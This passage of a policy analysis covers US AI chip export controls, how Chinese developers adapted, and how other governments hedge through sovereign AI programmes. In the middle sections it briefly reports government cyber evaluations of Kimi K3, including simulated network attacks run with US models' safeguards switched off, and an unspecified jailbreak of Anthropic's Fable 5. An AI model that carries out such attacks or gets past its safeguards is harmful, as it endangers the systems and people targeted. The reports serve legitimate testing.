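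Lutnick's open statement of the policy's purpose probably contributed to China's action against the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting and acted partly for that reason. Even without the insult, the model by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger predicts that China would limit purchases as a defence.

This doesn't prove that selling chips would have failed under a different policy. Nvidia's supporters could fairly reply that nobody has tested since 2022 whether sales would keep China dependent on US chips, because Washington never offered good chips for long enough to build a business around them. The H200 reached large mainland buyers for about three months before Nvidia stopped shipping it. But after several reversals, Beijing would expect even a sincere offer not to last, so keeping China dependent is a much weaker reason to loosen the controls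 now than it was to avoid imposing them.

### Would Beijing have restricted imports anyway?

Beijing might have limited Nvidia's sales even if US policy had been steady. It had wanted domestic chips long before the controls, and Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that regulators were already discouraging companies from buying the H20, seven months before Washington restricted it. As Huawei's output grew, Beijing could be stricter. If so, the reversals affected the timing of the import limits but not the decision to impose them.

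The timing of Beijing's actions doesn't show whether the US reversals caused them. Beijing acted against the H20 and the H200 after Washington had reopened sales, which could look like a reaction to being cut off and then offered the chips again. But a long-standing plan to protect Chinese chipmakers would have led to the same timing, since Beijing has no need to keep out chips that Washington already refuses to sell.

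Beijing's treatment of the H20 before and after the ban is more informative. Before the ban, Chinese regulators expressed disapproval of the chip but let companies order $16 billion worth in one quarter. After Washington banned the H20 and then allowed sales again, Beijing objected strongly enough to stop almost all of them. The chip had not changed, and Chinese alternatives had improved only somewhat in the few months between.

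Even with this comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of Beijing's reaction was due to the reversal itself. The two governments had fought a severe tariff war in the spring of 2025, and Beijing may have been using import approvals as a bargaining tool, which Tang and Tran consider plausible for the H200 as well. Lutnick's remarks also came just as sales were reopening.

Geopolitical Monitor argues that sustained investment in domestic chips is China's best strategy when its foreign supplier is unreliable. The argument explains Beijing's incentives persuasively, but it understates how far China had already adopted that strategy. The reversals more likely made the strategy easier to enforce. In early 2025, a Chinese executive could tell regulators that the H20 was cheap, good and available. By 2026, that executive would have been asking them for permission to rely on a supplier that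 Washington had already cut off once without warning.

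## How have Chinese AI developers adapted?

Scarce computing power has probably slowed Chinese AI developers, and it has clearly changed how they work. They have designed models that need less computing power, published the weights of many of these models, and begun moving work to Huawei's chips. A Chinese model ranked third in the world on a widely used index in July 2026, but by December none was in the top ten.

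### How far behind are they?

How far Chinese models trail American ones depends on the measure. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and calculates how long Chinese models take to match American scores. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), does something similar with its own tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cyberattack skills. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, published its own estimate, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry*. Stanford HAI and Bloomberg Intelligence express the gap as a percentage, as reported in Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

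| Measured by | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek | V4 and the best models, April 2026 | 3–6 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
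| Stanford HAI | Best Chinese and US models, April 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Best Chinese and US models, June 2026 | 6% |

CAISI and DeepSeek disagree about V4 Pro mainly because they chose different tests. The model solved 96% of the problems from a university maths competition, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 44% on a private programming test that CAISI built, against GPT-5.5's 78%, and 32% on hacking challenges, against 71%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, sometimes without meaning to, so private tests are usually a better guide to its ability. CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls, so it may have a stake in the results, but it committed to its overall suite of tests in advance.

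The estimated lag also depends on how points are converted into months. By Epoch AI's own method, its 8-point gap between open and closed models corresponds to four months. But Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points takes about seven months. Models improve in jumps, so just after an American release, the best open model can be many points behind the frontier and still match an American model that is only a few months old.

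Percentage leads are the hardest to interpret. Stanford based an earlier version of its figure on a website that asks people to choose between two models' answers and rates the models much like chess players. If the 2026 figure has the same basis, a 2.7% lead on a rating of around 1,500 is about 40 points, and people would prefer the American model's answer only about 56% of the time. On CAISI's harder tests, GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points on a similar scale, which means it would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving.

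The gap also moved a lot during 2026. In October, the state media report *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put it at a record low of around 3%. Two months later, *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all ten top places on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind the leader, compared with a gap of 4 points in January. Part of the increase comes from changes to the index, which now gives more weight to private questions and to complex tasks that models carry out as agents. But the best American score also rose by 7 points in little more than a month, while the best Chinese score rose by 1.

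### The test of Kimi K3

The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the Chinese model that came third, on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models lag American ones by six to eight months. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to the blogger scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

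British and American government testers found a larger gap a week later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. One of them, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in Chrome into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, while the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (also called Zhipu), scored 24%. However, K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

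The other test simulated a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which the testers estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average over ten attempts, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the attack once, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times out of ten.

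The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, so Woodward and Rogoyski caution that K3 was not compared with the versions the public uses. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers called their results preliminary. K3 may also be closer to the frontier in other subjects. Still, V4 Pro similarly scored near the top on well-known public tests but did much worse on difficult cyber tasks.

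### Getting more from each chip

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is the best-documented example of a Chinese model designed to save computing. It is a "mixture of experts", a model made up of many smaller networks that uses only a few of them for each word fragment. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each fragment, so it needs roughly an eighteenth of the computing it would need if it used them all. DeepSeek trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The company put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments.

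The H800 chip exchanges data slowly because of the 2022 US export limits. DeepSeek's engineers worked around this by sending each word fragment to expert subnetworks on at most four servers and by dedicating 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to communication. This is one of the clearest cases of a US export rule shaping the design of a Chinese model.

DeepSeek also did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. An H800 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second, and the numbers take up half as much memory. But small rounding errors can build up over trillions of calculations, so DeepSeek scaled small blocks of numbers separately, regularly moved running totals into a more precise format and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on smaller models, training error with this method stayed within 0.25% of the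 16-bit version's.

Later work reduced the computation needed to run models. Normally, a model compares each new word fragment with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long documents. DeepSeek's V3.2 first does a quick scan of the earlier fragments, then makes the full comparison with only 2,048 of them, or about 2% of a 100,000-fragment document.

Not all Chinese companies have kept their models small, though. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) describes three approaches. Moonshot bet on scale with K3, Z.ai spends more computing on improving a model after its initial training, and DeepSeek concentrates on efficient infrastructure and wants to design its own chips. Both DeepSeek and Z.ai are building gigawatt-scale data centres. These companies evidently think they need more chips even with efficient methods.

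### Moving to Huawei's chips

By mid-2026, Chinese developers were competing partly on whether their models could run at scale on domestic chips, according to DIGITIMES's *China's next AI frontier is silicon, not smarter models* (2026). Training models on these chips is harder than running them, because a single fault can interrupt a job that occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

Huawei has shown that training on its chips is possible. In 2025 its researchers described training a 718-billion-parameter model, Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% of the chips' theoretical speed. In January 2026 Z.ai released an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. But Huawei's engineers know its chips better than any customer, and an image generator is a much smaller project than a frontier language model.

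The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run. People familiar with the work blamed unstable chips, slow connections between them and software weaker than Nvidia's. The problems delayed the model, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training but kept Huawei's for inference.

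*China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports that advanced computing power is scarce in China, while some weaker capacity is partly idle because of incompatible software and poor coordination between suppliers and users. A count of the country's chips therefore overstates the computing power that developers can use.

Using several kinds of chip to hedge against US policy also takes up engineers' time that developers could have spent improving their models.

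### Why publish the weights?

A company short of chips has a practical reason to publish its model's weights, because users can then supply their own computing power. Publishing the weights may also win foreign customers who don't want to send their data to China. DW, the German broadcaster, presents China's open models as a response to the chip controls.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for evidence of such a response on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted "forks", the copies programmers make of a project to work on it. They compared language-model projects with other projects, and activity in China with activity in the United States, around four policy dates. These were the dates of the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which mainly subsidised American chipmaking, and the chip controls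 of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

Forks (copies) of language-model projects rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese group and 0.012 in the American group, a difference of about one fork a week for every eight projects. Comparing the two countries should remove the effect of worldwide enthusiasm for AI, provided that programmers in both would otherwise have behaved alike.

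The study has serious weaknesses. Jin and colleagues guessed where programmers were from the time of day, assigning everything up to hour 17 to China and everything later to the United States. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, so the Chinese group probably includes most of the European working day and the morning on the American east coast. DeepSeek also released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, within the five-week window, so a surge of interest in V3 could look like a reaction to the controls.

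They also find that China's output of papers on efficient AI grew relative to America's after October 2022. But they compare the number of these papers, not their share of each country's AI papers, so general growth in Chinese AI research could produce the same result.

Jin and colleagues describe their findings as associations, and the study doesn't establish cause. Chinese policy encouraged open collaboration as early as 2015, long before the chip controls. Because none of the four dates marked a reversal, the study also can't show whether instability matters separately from strictness.

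Chinese developers' openness also has limits. Alibaba has published more than 100 versions of one model family but offered its larger Qwen3-Max only through its own service. Moonshot published K3's weights, but under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Huxiu describes such licences as an attempt to earn money from the models. If openness costs Chinese companies too much revenue, they may publish less, which would also affect the many foreign users of their models.

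### Is compute the main limit?

Chinese developers have often said that a shortage of computing power holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could put enormous amounts into research. He gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. In its paper on V3.2, DeepSeek also attributes the model's narrower knowledge to using less computing power in training.

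Chinese AI companies are behaving as if the shortage were real, though their executives may exaggerate it to excuse weak results or win import approvals. Caixin's *算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) reports that model releases have slowed and that developers are turning to office software and other applications for growth. Users of DeepSeek's chat service began running into limits on 15 November 2026, the day before the US government released its rule on rented chips.

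That rule may make the shortage much worse. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing K3. K3, China's best model of the summer, therefore depended on a supply that Washington restricted four months later. Insiders say that if Moonshot loses this supply entirely, the time between its top models could grow from six months to a year or more, which would push Kimi K4 to mid-2027. At the frontier's recent pace on Epoch AI's index, six extra months would set Moonshot back about 7 points. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but is now aiming for the end of the year, and the new restrictions could delay it further.

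Money is a constraint too. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI build-out at only 15–20% of American investment. Huxiu estimates that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot together earn about $2 billion a year, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. The shortages of money and chips reinforce each other, since a company without chips can't serve many paying customers. But for DeepSeek at least, finding enough good chips looks harder than paying for them. Its first outside funding round raised about 50 billion yuan, which Liang reportedly wants to spend within six months. At Huawei's recent prices, that sum would buy about 200,000 Ascend 950 cards, or 13% of Huawei's expected output this year.

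### Efficient methods spread

A shortage of chips can limit Chinese developers and still make them more efficient. Expensive chips give engineers more reason to save compute, just as high rare earth prices led manufacturers to find ways to use less. But if the shortage had given Chinese developers a large, lasting advantage in efficiency, their models should clearly beat American ones trained with the same amount of compute.

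Epoch AI's data allow a rough comparison. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 both date from the summer of 2025, and each took nearly 5×10²⁴ operations to train. Qwen3 scored about 146 on Epoch AI's index and gpt-oss about 141, a gap equal to roughly four months of progress. However, the margins of error overlap, and OpenAI had designed its model to be especially cheap to run. Chinese developers may have had a modest advantage in efficiency, but this comparison doesn't show a large one.

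American companies can adopt the same methods, many of which began in the United States. Google researchers developed large mixture-of-experts models years before DeepSeek, and Nvidia built 8-bit arithmetic into the H100. DeepSeek's improvements are in published papers that its competitors can read. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has more than 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek. If DeepSeek doubled its efficiency, the effective gap would halve, but it would return to its original size once OpenAI used the same technique.

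Chinese models have lost much of their price advantage. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 cost $0.94 per task on its index, against $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By December, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task, about five times as much as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, and scored 15 points lower.

Training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, so a 36-fold disadvantage is equivalent to a lag of more than two years. Chinese models are only months behind, so their developers must be making up for much of their shortage of chips. They do this partly through efficient design and partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Distillation helps a developer follow the leader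 more cheaply, but it is much less useful for overtaking. American companies are now trying to prevent distillation, and Cornelißen lists their efforts alongside the chip rules as a reason for Chinese delays.

Finding more efficient methods also takes computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. American companies increasingly use AI for this research, and the Council on Foreign Relations suggests this may be widening their lead. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from under 1% to 26%. As AI does more of this work, companies with more chips may find more efficient methods faster.

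## How are other countries hedging?

China can fall back on its own chipmakers and developers when the United States restricts supply, but almost every other country gets its best chips and models from American companies. Many governments had already been funding sovereign AI projects for two or three years when the United States cut foreigners off from two finished models in June 2026. South Korea has since committed a lot of new money to its own model, but few other governments have clearly changed their budgets in response so far.

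### The order of 12 June

The Commerce Department's letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, from the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Fable 5 was a public model, released only days earlier, with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards, and Anthropic offered it to selected organisations that wanted to find flaws in their own software.

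According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and concluded that it had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic then switched off both models for all users because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from the rest.

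The government changed course twice in the next three weeks, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of trusted companies and agencies, all American. On 30 June Commerce lifted the order, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after it disappeared. After weeks of negotiation, the European Union had secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June, but lost it within days.

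The order restricted AI models but not chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser call it the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model. It did not directly affect foreign companies waiting for Nvidia servers, but the same agency decides, under the same law, whether those servers can be exported. The agency had just shown that it would act by private letter, without notice or published criteria. The Diffusion Rule's tiers had favoured 18 allies, whereas this order treated British and Chinese users alike.

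The order lasted nineteen days, about 5% of a year, and customers kept Anthropic's other models throughout, so it barely changed the average supply of AI. Like the soybean embargo of 1973, it is therefore a fairly good test of how buyers react to unpredictability alone. The test is imperfect because the way the order ended made further restrictions more likely. Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government, according to a letter reported by DW, but it reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement (Baran, 2026). Around the same time, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request. A foreign customer could sensibly expect future access to be somewhat narrower as well as less predictable.

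US allies first asked for their access back. Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* (Chandler, 2026), and reports suggested that the US would refuse Britain. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight (Woodward and Rogoyski). By 16 June, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) was describing a rush towards sovereign AI, though no government could have changed its budget in the four days since the shutdown.

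*The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) compares the order to Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance in 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. After the leaks, customers abroad looked for alternatives to American technology, and Germany's chancellor called for a "European internet". The distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Yet Europeans still buy most of their cloud computing from American companies. If the events of June 2026 follow the same pattern, they will affect European law and politics for years without greatly reducing what Europe buys.

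### What the CNAS index counts

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) is the most complete record of national AI projects outside the United States and China. It includes projects that meet three conditions. A government must give the project material support and back it with a document such as a law or contract. The project must aim to strengthen national security, the economy or the country's culture. It must also involve real AI infrastructure, a model or a dataset. Where budgets are public, the government must contribute at least $2 million to infrastructure or $250,000 to a model or dataset.

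These thresholds are deliberately low so that poorer countries can qualify. A $2 million cluster therefore counts the same as Abu Dhabi's government AI cloud, which has a listed budget of $3.54 billion. Even budgets can be misleading. The Abu Dhabi project has just over 4,000 Nvidia chips, or nearly $900,000 per chip, so most of the money must be for something else.

Pablo Chavez, who helps run the index, counted about 40 projects in late 2024 and nearly 130 in January 2026. Version 2.0, described in CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), lists 184 projects in 67 countries as of mid-2026, more than 170 of them for infrastructure or models. Of the 184, 41 began in 2026, which leaves 143 from before then, more than the nearly 130 Chavez had counted in January. CNAS presumably added older projects it had missed, so some of the apparent growth comes from better counting.

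Governments started 51 projects in the second half of 2025, more than in any other half-year, and 41 in the first half of 2026. Nearly all of these must have begun before 12 June, so the order can't explain them, but earlier American decisions might. The surge followed the Diffusion Rule and a year of tariff disputes, and four months before the order, Chavez attributed much of the interest in sovereign AI to unease about US policy. But AI was also improving quickly, which gave governments a reason to invest regardless of US policy.

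Most countries in the index are doing very little. Forty percent of them back a single project. The ten biggest spenders account for about 90% of disclosed investment, and the UAE and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. These totals include money that governments have announced but not spent.

More than three-fifths of infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one, so about half of all the projects involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects.

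The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between the April and August versions, and such projects make up about half of those added in 2026. This is probably because many of the newer projects haven't chosen a supplier or named one. The entry for a shared cluster at the University of Cape Town, for example, doesn't identify its chips. The rise could also be a sign that governments are avoiding American suppliers, but that is less likely. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

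### Budgets and contracts since June

South Korea offers the best evidence that the June order changed what a government buys. In July, *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reported that fears over access to foreign models had sped up plans for a domestic one to defend critical infrastructure. At the end of August, Ha Jung-woo, the new vice-chair of the president's AI council, cited the order as a reason for South Korea to keep building its own AI. Ha warned that controls on the best models could return at any time, according to *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026).

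Five weeks later the government announced a new frontier model project. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that the state will invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) and that participating companies must match it. If they match it in full, the project will have about $7 billion, which is less than Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for a single recent quarter. The project starts in March 2027, and its stated goal is to compete with the leading Chinese open models. The older national model programme will continue, but Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, finds it unclear how the government will divide the work between them.

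South Korea's government plans to spend 3.9 trillion won, more than four-fifths of the project's 4.7 trillion won budget, on 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. The project would rely on American chips even though officials justify it partly by the risk of American export controls. The plan still makes some sense, because Washington can cut off access to a model in an evening, while chips keep working after delivery. If the chips arrive, South Korea would be exchanging the risk of a sudden cutoff for one that takes effect more slowly.

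The project is part of a much larger increase in government spending. President Lee Jae Myung plans to spend 21.3 trillion won (about $16 billion) on AI, chips and data centres in 2027, nearly twice this year's amount (Stan, 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*). On 2 December the National Assembly passed the science ministry's budget, which includes 9.4 trillion won for AI (ZDNet Korea, 김 (2026), *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은*).

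South Korea can also afford to do this because it makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. The chip boom has brought in so much extra tax that the government expects its deficit to fall from 3.9% of GDP to 0.1% next year, even with a record budget. Even before the order, the government wanted South Korea to become one of the top three AI powers, so the order probably did more to persuade it to try to build a frontier model than to increase its total spending on AI.

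Other governments have done less or have not yet decided what to do. Canada's budget proposes financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity (NetNewsLedger, *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada’s technology*, 2026). At the $38 billion per gigawatt mentioned earlier, that capacity would cost about $19 billion to build, so private investors would probably have to pay most of it. After the order, India's government began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure (Kumar, *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*), which may lead to spending but doesn't commit the government to any.

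Britain signed its first contracts under a £180 million procurement programme in December, but they are small. Mistral, ASML, Airbus, Siemens and other European companies agreed in Paris that month to cooperate on AI computing capacity.

Most governments can't draft and pass a new budget in six months, so the modest response so far doesn't show that the order had little effect. The budgets they pass in 2027 will be better evidence. If countries that relied heavily on American models increase their spending more than countries that didn't, that would be especially good evidence of an effect, because rising enthusiasm for AI would affect both groups.

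### The Gulf states' bargain

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have responded to American control over chips mainly by aligning more closely with the United States. G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments around the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the US and UAE governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it.

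Despite good relations, the Commerce Department took until November 2025, six months after the announcement, to authorise sales to G42 itself and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. That is about 80,000 H100-equivalents, or 5% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Humain plans to have much more, with about six gigawatts of data centres by 2034.

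Both countries have promised to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States, and American companies will earn a great deal from the Gulf data centres. Cutting off supply would therefore hurt the United States too, which makes its promises to the Gulf states more believable than its promises to most customers. But the bargain also gives Washington more ways to apply pressure. If it can order Anthropic to stop serving foreigners, it could presumably give OpenAI and Oracle a similar order about a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

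The UAE seems aware of this risk, since it has kept other options open. It develops its own Falcon models, and CNAS reports that the country also has a national model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Few countries could copy the whole approach, because it depends on cheap energy and a very large investment fund.

### Programmes in Europe and Asia

The EU is hedging by pooling resources. In February 2025 the European Commission announced plans to raise €20 billion, partly from private investors, for four or five data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Europe also has Mistral, a French developer of capable open-weight models, and ASML, whose lithography machines the United States can't replace. 김 describes the companies' agreement in Paris as an attempt to combine French models, German manufacturing and Dutch chip equipment. Europe still has no company that designs competitive AI chips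 and no factory that could make them.

Britain spends far less and concentrates on using AI well. It has set up a £500 million sovereign AI fund for promising companies. One of its December contracts went to Doubleword, which will spend 18 months cutting the cost of running models on Britain's national computers and will compare open-weight with closed models for government work. Another went to Arondite, which is developing a way for defence systems to adopt new AI models without other parts being replaced. This sort of work gets much less attention than a national model, but it may be one of the cheapest hedges available, because a ministry that can change models in a day is much less vulnerable to losing one.

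India approved about 104 billion rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years for its IndiaAI Mission in 2024. The country leads the CNAS index with 11 projects. By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 model projects from 506 proposals, 12 for large models and eight for small ones that cost less to run. It also subsidises computing power and decides who gets it. Most of that computing power still comes from American chips, so the government can allocate it among Indian developers but cannot guarantee the supply.

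Japan has the most ambitious hardware programme. In November 2024 the government announced at least 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) of support for chips and AI by 2030. Much of this effort goes into Rapidus, a new company that aims to mass-produce some of the world's most advanced chips from 2027. If Rapidus succeeds, Japan could make advanced processors as well as buy them, which would help it withstand a long cut-off far more than another data centre would. But Rapidus uses technology licensed from IBM and machines from ASML. It also isn't a response to the American reversals since 2025, because Japan founded it in 2022, largely because it was worried about relying on Taiwan and wanted to rebuild its own industry.

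| Country | Public money | What it is building | What a foreign government could still withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | $3.54 billion for one project; among the two largest spenders overall | Gigawatt-scale data centres; Falcon models | Chips and the services of American operators |
| Saudi Arabia | Held by state-owned Humain | Data centres; Arabic models | Chips |
| EU | Part of a planned €20 billion | Four or five large data centres | Chips, though not lithography machines |
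| UK | £500 million fund; £180 million for procurement | Support for start-ups; cheaper ways to run models | Chips and the best closed models |
| India | About $1.25 billion over five years | 20 models; subsidised computing | Chips |
| Japan | At least 10 trillion yen by 2030, including chips | An advanced chip factory; models trained from scratch | Lithography machines and, for now, AI chips |
| South Korea | 21.3 trillion won in 2027, plus 4.7 trillion for a frontier model | A frontier model; data centres; chip plants | AI chips and lithography machines |

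The amounts in the table aren't strictly comparable, since they cover different periods and some include private money. Every programme depends on American-designed chips for at least the next few years. The countries differ more in how they could respond to a cut-off, since Britain and India lack the leverage that South Korea and the Netherlands have.

Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, could give some partners more leverage of this kind. Kerry put its membership at 24 governments in July 2026. Chavez argues that countries that help produce AI hardware gain influence, because a breakdown would then hurt everyone in the network. Countries that only receive American equipment remain subject to Washington's discretion.

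Some governments have decided not to compete at the frontier. An official from Singapore's Economic Development Board said in November that the country was not a suitable place to develop frontier models and would rather attract foreign AI companies to test their products there. Poorer countries often have less choice. In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, Grigorian notes that high public debt leaves many of them little to spend on AI industrial policy, and recommends helping businesses adopt existing technology instead. This is sensible even for a government that worries about being cut off, because waiting lets it decide later, when it knows more, whether to invest in its own models.

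### Open-weight models as insurance

A government can protect itself against another June 2026 quite cheaply by keeping a copy of a good open-weight model and enough chips to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 2.8 terabytes when stored at eight bits each. They would fit in the memory of 24 Nvidia H200 chips with some room to spare. At the $27,000 per chip reported in late 2025, those chips would cost about $650,000. Serving a whole civil service would take many more, but emergency access for the most important users would cost a tiny fraction of the $3.5 billion that Seoul is putting into its frontier project.

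CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the June ban made open models more attractive because no country can suddenly ban their use. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries may turn away from American AI, most likely to Chinese products. Neither prediction had come true by the middle of 2026. Three-fifths of the foreign open-weight models that national projects build on are American. Meta's Llama is the most common, used in 14 of the 25 projects that disclose a base. Chinese models had spread to six countries, up from almost none before 2025. The figures end too early to show any effect of the ban.

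American open weights are also a hedge against the American government, since Washington can't recall weights once they are published. A country that only wants to keep its hospitals running therefore doesn't need a Chinese model. It might still choose one for better performance, or because it expects American companies to publish fewer good models in future.

A copied model gives more protection for some tasks than for others. K3 did much worse than the best closed American models in simulated cyberattacks, so it would replace Mythos for finding security flaws less well than it would replace an ordinary chatbot for drafting letters. A saved copy also falls further behind the frontier over time. If a country relies on an open model that is seven months behind, about the average Chinese lag, and new open releases stop, its model will be 19 months behind a year later. Open weights can keep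 services running through a cut-off of a few months, but they give little protection against one that lasts several years.

### Beijing's control over new releases

Beijing could stop new releases of Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe open weights as a hedge that is both more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume. They suggest, for instance, that China might restrict its companies' models if someone used one to attack Chinese interests. Compliance Week argues that Beijing could control who receives a finished model, and whether its weights leave the country, with only a few additions to rules it published in 2023.

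On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

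The draft does not restrict existing copies of Qwen or Kimi, so Egypt or Thailand could keep using the models they have. Kazakhstan may be more exposed. CNAS reports that its national model relied on direct technical support from the Chinese company 01.AI and reportedly on a base model that 01.AI has not published. A company might need a licence to provide the same service for a newer model.

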